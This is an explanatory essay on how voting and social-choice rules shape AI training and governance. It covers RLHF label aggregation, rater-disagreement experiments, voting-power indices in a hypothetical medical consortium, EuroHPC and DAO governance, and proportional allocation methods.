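When raters disagree about the same comparison, many prominent developers record only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise, according to Halpern and colleagues, so a split of 60 to 40 becomes 100 to 0. An answer's Borda score then equals the share of other answers that it beats by majority vote. The rewards therefore follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

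| Data used for training | A | B | C | Paraphrase of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' splits | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | – |
| Raters' splits, with the paraphrase added | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Majority labels | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | – |

Majority labels make A the winner, as a supporter of Condorcet would want. But they record a narrow majority and a unanimous vote the same way, so the data no longer show that 120 raters put A last. When preferences form a cycle of three, each option wins one contest, so all three tie under the Copeland rule. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) note in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such ties are common.

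Assigning one rater to each comparison produces all-or-nothing labels without a majority vote. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each comparison has only one rater. That rater's choice may still differ from what most raters would have chosen.

### An experiment with real raters

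*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such choices change a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five responses to prompts about gender. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. Each pair had about three raters on average, who disagreed in 85% of cases.

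Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. The researchers then trained seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

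Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In all three comparisons, the models that scored worse were trained on feedback from the group that had rated the original responses more generously. A similar effect could matter to the clinics if their nurses are more willing than hospital consultants to call an answer acceptable.

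The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The table gives the change relative to a model without this training.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

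Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking the majority rating. Some of this difference may come from the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but taking a majority leaves at most one label per response, and requiring full agreement discards most responses. Averaging also leaves one label per response but did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Coarser scales also weakened the effect. When the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, the change in toxicity was −0.198.

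Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods improve safety, but they compared the methods only on toxicity, as scored by one model that agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The comparison shows that how disagreement among raters is handled changes a model's behaviour, but a less toxic model does not necessarily give each group of raters a fairer say.

### Remedies and what they cost

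Procaccia and colleagues deal with duplicates by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. In one illustration, three answers at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth answer next to the third gives that pair a combined weight of 0.42, slightly more than the third had alone. They prove that reward learning with these weights is robust to approximate clones, and in the Paris study the average rewards hardly changed.

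The method depends on someone deciding which answers count as similar, and answers with similar wording can mean opposite things, such as "Take the dose now" and "Do not take the dose now." The proof also requires raters' choices to vary smoothly, so that raters split almost evenly between near-duplicates. The paraphrase in the missed-dose example breaks this condition because every rater prefers the original. Even if A and the paraphrase share A's former weight equally, the paraphrase still changes the winner, with A scoring 0.65 and B 0.63 when comparisons of an answer with itself count as ties.

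*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Two versions of the language model then play a game in which each writes an answer, and its payoff is the estimated chance that a rater prefers its answer to the other's. Training aims for the game's Nash equilibrium, which here is a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time. Such an equilibrium always exists if the model can choose among answers at random.

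The choice between a standard reward model and a Nash equilibrium matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 102 hospital raters rank three styles of answer X, Y, Z, 98 clinic raters rank them Y, Z, X, and 100 university raters rank them Z, X, Y. The Borda scores are 0.507 for X and 0.497 for each of the others, so a standard reward model scores X highest, and strong enough training produces almost only X. The Nash equilibrium uses X 33.3% of the time, Y 32% and Z 34.7%. Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three groups and argue that the mixture represents them better. The mixture also changes only slightly if a few raters join or leave.

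How often this matters depends on how common cycles are. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports a proof by Liu and colleagues (2025) that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of raters grows, if preferences are general enough. Real preferences often have more structure, and preferences over answers that run from permissive to cautious may produce no cycles.

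There is also a mathematical case for the Nash method. Halpern and colleagues describe work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how far a method can fall short of the best possible average benefit when it has only anonymous comparisons. Let η measure how reliably raters choose the answer that benefits them more. When η is large, the best possible average benefit is at worst about η/2 times what the Nash method delivers, and no method has a better worst case. For standard reward learning without the penalty on drift, the worst-case ratio is at least about η and may grow as fast as η².

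The consortium would lose some predictability, because two patients who ask the same question could get different kinds of answer. The Nash method also doesn't protect a minority from a settled majority. In the missed-dose example, A beats both alternatives, so the equilibrium gives A every time, even though 120 people rank it last. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the combined probability that the answer and its copies receive, but adding near-copies can. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summarising text, with a language model as judge, which is quite different from giving contested medical advice.

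Siththaranjan and colleagues aim first to detect disagreement. Their distributional method estimates a range of rewards for each answer, and a wide range suggests that raters are applying different standards. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model that judged answers by the low end of their range did so in 13.4%, though its accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Distributional models that did not judge by the low end did worse than the standard one. Judging by the low end is also a choice of voting rule, because it gives great weight to whoever likes an answer least.

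Another problem is that a real reward model cannot set each answer's reward independently, because it must also score answers it has never seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that when rewards are a linear function of an answer's features, standard training can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. They propose a version of the Copeland rule that never overrides a unanimous preference. The rule requires only the unanimous preferences and the majority preference between each pair of answers, but engineers would have to estimate both from samples. The proposal is theoretical and does not aim to outperform existing methods.

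Developers can also ask each rater for more than one comparison. With only one per person, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of rater exist and how common each is. Developers could then choose a rule that protects the worst-off group. This approach takes more of the raters' time and requires a dataset that records which comparisons came from the same person.

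### What the members have agreed to

When the hospital, the clinics and the university pool their feedback and train one model on it, they adopt a single rule for all three. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that many machine-learning systems already make collective choices in this way, often without anyone examining the values built into them. In the missed-dose example, the engineers can change which answer wins by adding a paraphrase or replacing the raters' splits with majority labels, though the members may think they have only agreed to share data.

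They can also change it by collecting more labels from one member than another. Suppose the 180 raters who favour A are all 100 hospital staff and 80 from the university, while the clinics' 100 staff and the other 20 from the university favour B. If the hospital and the university each contribute 5,000 comparisons but the busier clinics contribute only 1,000, A's score rises to 0.82 and B's falls to 0.59, so the clinics lose influence even though no one proposed reducing their vote.

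Writing the model's principles from public input would not avoid the problem, because someone must still combine people's views on those principles. Giving each member its own version of the model would avoid some conflicts, but not those over behaviour that all three must share. If the members train one model, they can openly choose the rule for combining labels. Before training, they could ask the engineers to score the same comparisons with Borda, Copeland and Nash methods and show them the questions on which the winning answers differ. The engineers would need to record which member each label came from. Otherwise, the clinics could not tell whether their preferred answer lost because most staff disagreed with them or because their nurses had less time to label.

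## Who has a vote and how much it counts

In the last example, the clinics lost influence because their nurses had less time to label answers. To set influence deliberately, the consortium must decide who gets a vote and how much each vote counts. People can argue for a vote, or for more weight, on five main grounds: being affected, membership, population, funding and expertise.

### Five grounds for a vote

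Suppose the hospital serves 90,000 patients, the clinics 40,000 and the university's health service 10,000. The hospital pays 50% of the cost of the shared system, the university 49% and the clinics 1%. Three of the grounds then give each member a definite share of the votes:

| Ground | Hospital | Clinics | University |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership (one vote each) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Population served | 64% | 29% | 7% |
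| Funding | 50% | 1% | 49% |

One vote per member is simple and suits institutions that joined on the same terms and must follow the same rules. But each group's share of the votes depends on an earlier decision about whom to admit. If the clinic network split into three legal entities and each joined, the clinics would hold three of the five votes.

Allocating votes by population gives patients equal weight wherever they get their care. But it gives the hospital 64% of the votes, enough to win every simple majority vote alone. The hospital's managers would also be voting on behalf of 90,000 people they may never have consulted.

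The argument for weighting votes by funding is that funders bear the loss if the system fails and may leave if they have no say. But a group of poor clinics may pay only 1% of the cost even though their nurses rely on the model more than anyone else. Funders can also receive computing time instead of votes in return for their money.

Expertise helps most on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a dose is safe, and less on choices that involve values. A pharmacist can estimate how many errors a second check would prevent, but that estimate doesn't settle how long patients should wait for the check. The members would also disagree about who the experts are, since a clinic nurse knows things about rural care that a university researcher does not.

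If votes go to the people affected, patients have the strongest claim, because they suffer most from bad advice. Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as those affected, and say that they will often include the public at large. But who is affected depends on which options are being considered. If the members consider offering the model to pharmacies in the next county, people there have a stake in the decision only because someone put that option on the agenda. Even when it is clear who is affected, organisers have to find them and persuade them to take part, which *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) describes as a continuing practical challenge for AI projects.

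The consortium could let each member speak for its own patients, but members' interests sometimes conflict with those of their patients. The hospital might want the model to handle more messages to save staff time, while its patients would rather hear from a nurse. A patients' panel could instead advise the members or have its own vote. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups and similar bodies could represent people who lack technical knowledge. The members would then have to choose the group, and one that drew its support mostly from the city might neglect rural patients.

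No single ground for giving people a vote suits every decision. Patients have a strong claim to vote on what the model may tell them, but a much weaker claim to vote on which brand of processor to buy. Bachmann and colleagues similarly say that the weights given to different groups may need to change between stages of development.

### Equal voters or weighted voters

Weighting voters by their stake conflicts with anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same when voters exchange ballots. Suppose votes are allocated by funding, so the hospital has 50, the university has 49 and the clinics together have 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. If the hospital and the clinics vote yes and the university votes no, the proposal passes with 51 votes. If the hospital and the university then exchange ballots, the proposal gets only 50 votes and fails.

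Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always the right requirement for an AI system. Some stakeholders may deserve more consideration because the system affects them more, and anonymity rules that out.

Anonymity does have the practical advantage that nobody has to measure anyone's stake. If weights are negotiable, every member has a reason to exaggerate how much a decision matters to it, and the consortium has no common scale for comparing a nurse's dependence on the model with a researcher's. The members could avoid some of these problems by changing who votes instead of how much each vote counts. For example, only clinic staff and patients might vote on how the model handles rural referrals, with one vote each. Anonymity would then hold among those who vote, but the members would have to agree on who may vote on each decision.

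### Voting weight and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. In a weighted vote, each member i has a weight wᵢ, and a proposal passes if the weights of those voting yes add up to at least a quota q. A winning coalition is any group whose combined weight reaches the quota. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would fall below the quota without that member.

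The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf introduced in the 1960s, counts how often each member is critical. If ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which member i is critical, then

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

With weights of 50 for the hospital, 49 for the university and 1 for the clinics, and a quota of 51, there are three winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
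| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital and university | 99 | Hospital, university |
| Hospital and clinics | 51 | Hospital, clinics |
| All three | 100 | Hospital |

The hospital is critical three times and the other two once each, so the indices are 3/5 for the hospital and 1/5 each for the university and the clinics. The university pays 49 times as much as the clinics but has the same power, because either can complete a majority with the hospital, and together they have only 50 votes, one short of a majority.

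The quota matters as much as the weights. If the members raise it from 51 to 52, the hospital and the clinics can no longer pass a proposal without the university. The clinics are then never critical, so their index drops to zero, and the hospital and the university have 1/2 each. These values stay the same for every quota up to 99. At 100, every proposal needs all three members, and each has an index of 1/3.

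Small weights can also matter a great deal. Suppose the consortium returns to a quota of 51 and gives a patients' panel a single vote, making 101 in all. The university, the clinics and the panel can now reach 51 together, so the hospital can no longer block a proposal alone. The hospital's index falls to 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each, which means the panel has as much power with one vote as the university has with 49.

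The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, considers every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time, and measures each member's power as the share of orders in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains that the Banzhaf index gives every coalition equal weight, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index takes account of the order in which members join. The three members can join in six orders. The hospital makes the difference in four and each of the others in one, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Deegan–Packel index considers only winning coalitions in which every member is critical, and divides the credit for each coalition equally among its members. It gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

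The hospital therefore has four, three or two times as much power as either of the others, depending on the index. The indices can differ far more in larger bodies. In the United Nations Security Council, a permanent member has about 100 times as much power as a non-permanent member on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 times as much on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times as much on the Deegan–Packel index (Abe, 2026, *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*). A precise figure for a member's power therefore deserves some suspicion. But all three indices give the university and the clinics equal power, and the members could use any of them to discover this before they sign an agreement.

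None of these indices accounts for what the members want. If the hospital and the clinics nearly always agree on medical questions, the university will usually lose, whatever its index. The indices also leave out the power that comes from drafting the proposals or running the cluster.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Suppose patients could vote, and each member had to cast its whole weight the way a majority of its own patients wanted. In 1946, Lionel Penrose argued that to give every voter equal power in such a system, a member's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

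A patient's vote changes the final result only if it decides the vote among that member's patients, and the member's vote then decides the result. Take a member with n = 2m + 1 patients. One patient decides its vote if the other 2m split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, the probability of an even split is

(2m)! / (m! × m! × 2^(2m)) ≈ √(2 / (πn))

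If five voters each choose independently between two options with equal probability, the chance that any one vote decides the outcome is exactly 6/16, or 37.5%. The chance is about 0.80% with 10,000 voters, 0.40% with 40,000 and 0.27% with 90,000. Each person's vote is therefore about a third as likely to decide the outcome in a population of 90,000 as in one of 10,000.

Now let Bᵢ be the probability that member i's vote decides the result when the other members are also equally likely to vote either way. A patient's total power is

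Bᵢ × √(2 / (πnᵢ))

This is equal for all patients if Bᵢ is proportional to √nᵢ. The square roots of 90,000, 40,000 and 10,000 are 300, 200 and 100, so the hospital, the clinics and the university should have power in the ratio 3:2:1.

The consortium cannot use these numbers directly as voting weights. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the hospital can win with either of the others, and they cannot win without it. The winning coalitions are the same as in the funding example, so the ratio of power is again 3:1:1. A hospital or university patient then has about a 0.20% chance of deciding the result, and a clinic patient has about a 0.10% chance.

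Adjusting the weights would not help. As long as two separate groups can never both win, three members can have only four patterns of Banzhaf indices: 1, 0 and 0; 1/2, 1/2 and 0; 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5; or 1/3 each. None of these is in the ratio 3:2:1. In bodies with many members, power usually follows weight more closely, and the rule is easier to apply. Even with three members, square-root weights are better than weights proportional to population, which would be 9, 4 and 1 and would let the hospital decide everything with 9 of the 14 votes.

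The main objection to Penrose's rule is that it assumes patients vote independently, each with an even chance of voting yes. If they did, the share voting yes in a group as large as the hospital's 90,000 patients would nearly always fall between 49.5% and 50.5%. A single result of 60% to 40% would be strong evidence against the assumption.

Patients are likely to share opinions because they read the same news and use the same services. Suppose that on each question, a common influence gives all of a member's patients the same chance of voting yes, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that one patient decides the member's vote is then exactly 1/n. For a hospital patient, it falls from about 1 in 376 to 1 in 90,000. If the common influence varies independently between members, patients have equal power only when each member's power is proportional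 to its population, so the square-root rule gives the hospital's patients too little power.

Defenders reply that Penrose's assumption is a way of being impartial, not a prediction. A constitution should last through many disputes that its drafters cannot foresee, so they should not build today's opinions into the weights. This is reasonable, but drafters who cannot foresee those disputes can still expect neighbours to think alike. It is also unclear whether fairness requires that everyone have an equal chance of deciding the result. A member of a large, like-minded group may never cast a deciding vote and still get what they want nearly every time.

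### How EuroHPC divides its votes

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs supercomputers on behalf of the European Union and participating states, some of which are outside the Union. Its statutes, which EUR-Lex publishes, use different grounds for different decisions. The European Commission, representing the Union, and each participating state appoint one member of the governing board. The board must try to reach consensus first. If it has to vote, the Union casts 50% of the votes as a single block, and the states' half depends on the subject:

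| Decision | Who shares the states' half | Majority required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Administration, including budget, new members and the executive director | All participating states, equally | The Union and at least 50% of the states' votes |
| Plans for new supercomputers and choice of hosts | EU states only | The Union and at least 55% of those states, with at least 65% of their population |
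| Tenders for a supercomputer, and its sale or closure | States that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions | At least 75% of all votes |
| Research, skills, and links between computers | All participating states equally, then EU states only | The Union and at least 55% of the states' votes, then the majority used for new supercomputers |

Membership, population and funding all appear in this table. Experts can advise but not vote, because the chairs of the advisory groups attend board meetings only as observers. The private members, which are industry associations, have no vote either, although EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569* lists an obligation for them to bring in at least €900 million. Researchers who use the machines have no vote of their own.

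The Union has a veto over every decision, but the measure of how much power this gives it depends on the index used. The statutes name 29 states as members without further conditions, and with those 29, an administrative decision needs the support of the Union and 15 states. The Union has 29 times as many votes as any one state. It also has 29 times as much power on the Shapley–Shubik index, but only about 6.7 times as much on the Banzhaf index. Neither figure reflects the bargaining that takes place while the board seeks consensus.

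Weighting votes by contribution can also leave a major funder powerless. Suppose two states help the Union pay for a supercomputer, one providing 60% of the states' share and the other 40%. The Union has 50% of all votes, and the states have 30% and 20%. The Union and the state that paid more have 80% together, enough to approve a tender, but the Union and the state that paid less have only 70%, which is not enough. The vote of the state that paid less can therefore never change the result. If the two states had paid equal amounts, either could have formed the required majority with the Union.

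The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) extended this system to AI gigafactories, which are very large facilities for developing and running AI models. An earlier Council note on the draft, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), estimates that each will cost €3–5 billion. The Union still casts half of the board's votes. For most gigafactory decisions, including who will build one, only EU states share the other half, and the 55% and 65% thresholds apply. States' votes are weighted by their financial contributions only on matters concerning a gigafactory's public governance body, which represents the Commission and the states that fund the site. Decisions on those matters need 75% of all votes. Contributions in kind don't count towards a state's weight, although certified ones do for supercomputers.

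One effect is that states outside the EU lose some of their say. All participating states, including Norway, vote on the conditions for using the Union's share of time on supercomputers, but only the Union and EU states vote on the equivalent conditions for gigafactories.

The regulation also separates voting more sharply from paying. The Union may cover up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and participating states must at least match its contribution. If both pay 17%, the group that builds and operates the site must pay the other 66% and the running costs. That group manages the site but has no votes on EuroHPC's board. The Union and the states, however, receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. The consortium could copy this arrangement by giving the university computing hours for its 49% without giving it 49% of the votes on what the model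 tells patients.

### Weighting the groups themselves

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collect donated food and drive it to organisations that need it. Someone has to choose the recipient for each donation, and the most convenient one may not be the neediest. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the non-profit's staff to design an algorithm for this choice that uses stakeholder voting (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

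Each participant built a computer model of their own views on who should receive donations. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda count and gives the staff a recommendation with an explanation. People therefore state their views once, and their models can vote on every later donation. The consortium could use a similar method for routine decisions that come up too often for a meeting, such as which computing jobs to run first.

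The study collected individuals' views and also gave each group a weight. When the groups disagree, the weights can determine where the food goes. This could happen if volunteers' models tend to rank a food pantry ten minutes away above a needier one across the city, and recipient organisations' models tend to rank them the other way round. Giving every person one vote would also have weighted the groups, because the group with the most participants would have had the most influence.

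Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, trusted the resulting algorithm and considered it fair. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. However, the evidence comes from one small service and from people who had helped design the algorithm. The researchers also found that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

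The four groups did not include the people who eat the food, though recipient organisations might speak for them. Patients are in much the same position when the hospital votes on their behalf.

Someone also has to decide how much weight each group gets. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide this democratically, but a vote on weights would itself need weights. The consortium could avoid this regress if all three members agreed at its founding on a starting rule, such as one vote each, and used it to set the weights for particular kinds of decision. Patients would still depend on the founders to include them.

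### Votes that anyone can buy

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, manage software and money on a blockchain, a public digital ledger. Members generally vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, and most of these tokens are for sale. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 of the largest active DAOs, using token data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

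Unequal ownership is only part of the explanation. The researchers found that three common safeguards concentrate power further:

- Registration: 36 of the DAOs require holders to register before they vote. On average, only 21% of the tokens in these DAOs that could be eligible are registered. Many of the rest sit in accounts belonging to exchanges or lending services, where their owners cannot easily vote.
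- Locking: some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens for a period, so that nobody can buy votes, pass a damaging proposal and sell immediately. None of the DAOs that did this had suffered such an attack. But where the locks last for years, many holders hand their tokens to intermediaries, which lock them and keep the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power in the DAO Curve, and another, Aura, controls 65% in Balancer.
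- Delegation: most of the DAOs let holders pass their votes to someone else. In about a fifth of the DAOs studied, the ten largest delegates hold a share of the power more than five percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. In Gitcoin, the gap is 19.5 points.

The study compares existing organisations, so its results may partly reflect the kind of DAO that adopts a safeguard rather than the safeguard itself. The figures for intermediaries are the clearest evidence because they show votes moving from many owners to one company.

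Measurements of concentration also depend on whose tokens researchers count. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) examines Uniswap, a blockchain trading service. An earlier draft put the concentration of its voting tokens at 73.8%, but 38.7 percentage points of this came from an account the organisation controls and an address for destroyed tokens. Counting tokens can also understate concentration, because many holders never vote. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) therefore measures each participant's share of the votes cast.

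One popular measure is the Nakamoto coefficient, which *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) defines as the number of independent participants needed to control more than half of the votes. It is easy to understand but can miss important differences. The consortium scores 2 whether votes follow funding or each member has one vote. If votes follow funding, however, every winning coalition must include the hospital, while with one vote each, any two members can win without the third.

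DAOs can limit the concentration of voting power. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari et al., 2026) reports that DxDAO's members cannot transfer their voting tokens and that its largest voter has only about 5% of the power. In 0x, token holders can split their votes among several delegates, and 0x is the only DAO where the paper found that delegation spread power out.

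The consortium has no tokens, but it could create a similar market by accident. If votes followed computing credits and members could trade the credits, the clinics might sell theirs in a year when money was short and lose their votes too. The university could then gain a majority in votes on patient care because it needed more computing time for research. The members can prevent this by letting members trade credits but tying votes to membership.

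## Proportional methods for shared computing time and sets of rules

A member can have a fair share of the votes and still lose every decision. Suppose the consortium gives out ten equal blocks of computing time each month. All 100 staff at the university and 80 at the hospital support the same ten research projects. The other 120 staff, all 100 at the clinics and 20 at the hospital, support ten projects on rural care instead. If the staff vote on each block separately, research wins all ten by 180 to 120. Unless people change their minds, this happens every month, and the 40% of staff who support rural care never get any computing time.

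Each of those votes follows majority rule correctly, but the minority gets nothing because each vote is decided without regard to the others. If the staff choose all ten projects at once, they can use a rule that satisfies proportionality, the requirement that a group with a given share of the voters controls about that share of the outcome.

### Equal shares of computing time

Suppose the staff use approval voting, marking every project they support, and the ten projects with the most approvals win. Every research project has 180 approvals and every rural project has 120, so research projects still get all ten blocks.

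The justified representation axiom rules out this result. Suppose n voters fill k places. If at least n/k of them all approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters must approve one of the winners. Here n/k is 30, and the 120 rural supporters agree on ten projects but get none of them, so counting approvals violates the axiom.

The axiom is weak, however. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two-thirds of the voters get only one of three places and the axiom still holds. In the consortium, the axiom would allow one block for research and nine for rural care, because one block gives every research supporter something they approve. Extended justified representation is stricter. If a group is at least ℓ times as large as n/k and agrees on at least ℓ candidates, at least one of its members must approve ℓ or more winners. Here n/k is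 30, and there are 180 research supporters and 120 rural supporters, so only a split of six and four meets this requirement.

The method of equal shares, which Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced in 2020, always satisfies this stricter axiom. In the consortium it works like this:

1. Each of the 300 staff gets one token, and each block costs 30 tokens, so the staff together can pay for exactly ten.
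2. For every unfunded project, the organisers work out how its supporters could pay 30 tokens in equal parts. Anyone with less than an equal part left pays all they have, and the others cover the rest.
3. The organisers fund the project with the smallest equal part and deduct the payments.
4. They repeat this until no project's supporters have 30 tokens between them.

A research project costs each of its 180 supporters 1/6 of a token, and a rural project costs each of its 120 supporters 1/4. The organisers therefore fund research projects first. After six, the research supporters have no tokens left. The rural supporters still have one token each, enough to fund four rural projects.

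Real ballots are rarely this tidy. Suppose everyone also approves a project to back up patient records. It takes only 1/10 of a token from each person, so it gets a block first. The research supporters then have enough tokens for five of their own projects and the rural supporters for three, making nine in total. That leaves the groups with 12 and 18 tokens, which together would fund a tenth project, but they don't agree on one. A common remedy is to give everyone slightly more tokens until they can fund another project. Here both groups could fund their next project at the same point, so the consortium would also need a tie-break.

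The overlap also creates a reason to vote strategically. If the rural supporters leave the backup off their ballots, they keep all their tokens and are sure of four projects. But the backup then has no more approvals than any research project and may lose the tie-break, which would leave everyone without it. Very small groups can have too few tokens for a block. For example, if 25 people agree on a project that nobody else supports, they have only 25 tokens, which is not enough.

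### Dividing a training dataset

For training data the consortium needs percentages instead of a list of winners. Suppose each member submits one preferred mix:

| | Hospital notes | Clinic notes | Published research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Clinics | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| University | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |

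The average is a reasonable compromise, but members can manipulate it. If the hospital asks for 100% hospital notes, the share of hospital notes rises to 46.7%, closer to the 60% it really wants. The median resists exaggeration when there is one number to set. Here, though, the medians add up to only 60%, and scaling them up to 100% would bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

Rupert Freeman, David Pennock and colleagues proposed a solution in 2019. For each type of data, the organisers add four artificial ballots of 0, x, 2x and 3x, each capped at 100%, and take the median of all seven numbers. They raise x from zero until the three medians add up to 100%. In this case x stops at 33.3%. The seven numbers for hospital notes are then 0, 20, 20, 33.3, 60, 66.7 and 100, where 60 is the hospital's own ballot, and the median is 33.3%. If the hospital demands 100% instead of 60%, all three medians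 are still 33.3%. Freeman and colleagues proved that nobody can gain by misreporting under this method if people judge a mix by adding up its differences from their ideal.

Bachmann and colleagues point out two ways engineers can use the result. They can collect data until the dataset has this make-up, or keep the data they have and give each type the corresponding weight in training.

Portioning works less well when people want something left out entirely. If 180 staff want psychiatric notes to make up 10% of the data and 120 want none, an average gives 6%, so the notes stay in the dataset despite the 120 objections. Organisers could combine portioning with a vote on which types of data to exclude, as Bachmann and colleagues suggest. The members would still have to decide how many objections are enough to exclude a type.

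### Taking turns

The consortium makes many decisions one after another, without knowing what will come up next. Peters applies Phragmén's rule to this problem in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The rule, first proposed in 1894 for parliamentary elections, keeps track of who has already gotten what they wanted.

Suppose the staff vote every week on whether research or rural care gets the spare hours at night. Each week, the winning option's supporters split 360 points equally, so the 180 research supporters would get two points each, or the 120 rural supporters three each. The winner is the option whose supporters would each have the lower total after adding that week's points.

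| Week | Points per research supporter if research wins | Points per rural supporter if rural care wins | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Research |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Rural care |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Research |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Tie, broken for research |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Rural care |

After five weeks, research has won three times and rural care twice, and everyone has six points. More generally, Peters reports that if 30% of the voters agree on at least one option in every round, they get an option they approve in at least 30% of rounds. Groups that agree in only some rounds get a weaker guarantee.

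This arrangement's main weakness is that it counts every decision equally. The clinics could win four votes on night hours and lose the one on whether the model keeps working when their internet connection fails. Whoever sets the agenda could also add trivial votes for the clinics to win. Bachmann and colleagues would ideally give priority to those most affected by a decision, which brings back the problem of measuring each member's stake.

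Peters suggests using the same idea to train models on human feedback. Suppose 60% of raters dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If engineers combine the raters' rankings separately for each prompt, they will always get a recommendation against emojis. A proportional rule that follows each rater from prompt to prompt would recommend emojis on about 40% of prompts. Such a rule requires datasets that record who gave each rating, and nobody yet knows whether the proportions would survive the later stages of training. Raters' choices also mix taste with judgments about which answer is correct, and a group that is wrong about drug doses should not determine 40% of the answers about them.

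Some evidence on proportional rules comes from systems in which computer models vote for people, like the one Lee and colleagues built for food donations. Peters and his co-authors used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable crashes. They trained a model of each participant's views and let the models vote on further cases. Proportional rules produced decisions that reflected several points of view, while rules like the Borda count mostly followed the majority. Peters calls this evidence preliminary.

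### Electing a set of rules

Some developers train a language model to follow a written list of principles, which they call a constitution. Multi-winner voting is one way to choose the principles. Bachmann and colleagues note that it could provide formal guarantees that Collective Constitutional AI, a process for drafting a constitution from public input, lacks.

The consortium could hold such an election with the method of equal shares. If it has ten places to fill, and 180 staff approve one set of rules while 120 approve another, the result is again six from the first set and four from the second. But the staff can choose only from the rules on the ballot, so a rule that both groups would have liked cannot win if nobody thought of it.

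Fish and colleagues address this with generative social choice, which treats every possible statement as a candidate and uses a language model to search among them. The model predicts how highly a person would rate a statement, based on what that person has written, and writes new statements that a group of a given size would rate highly.

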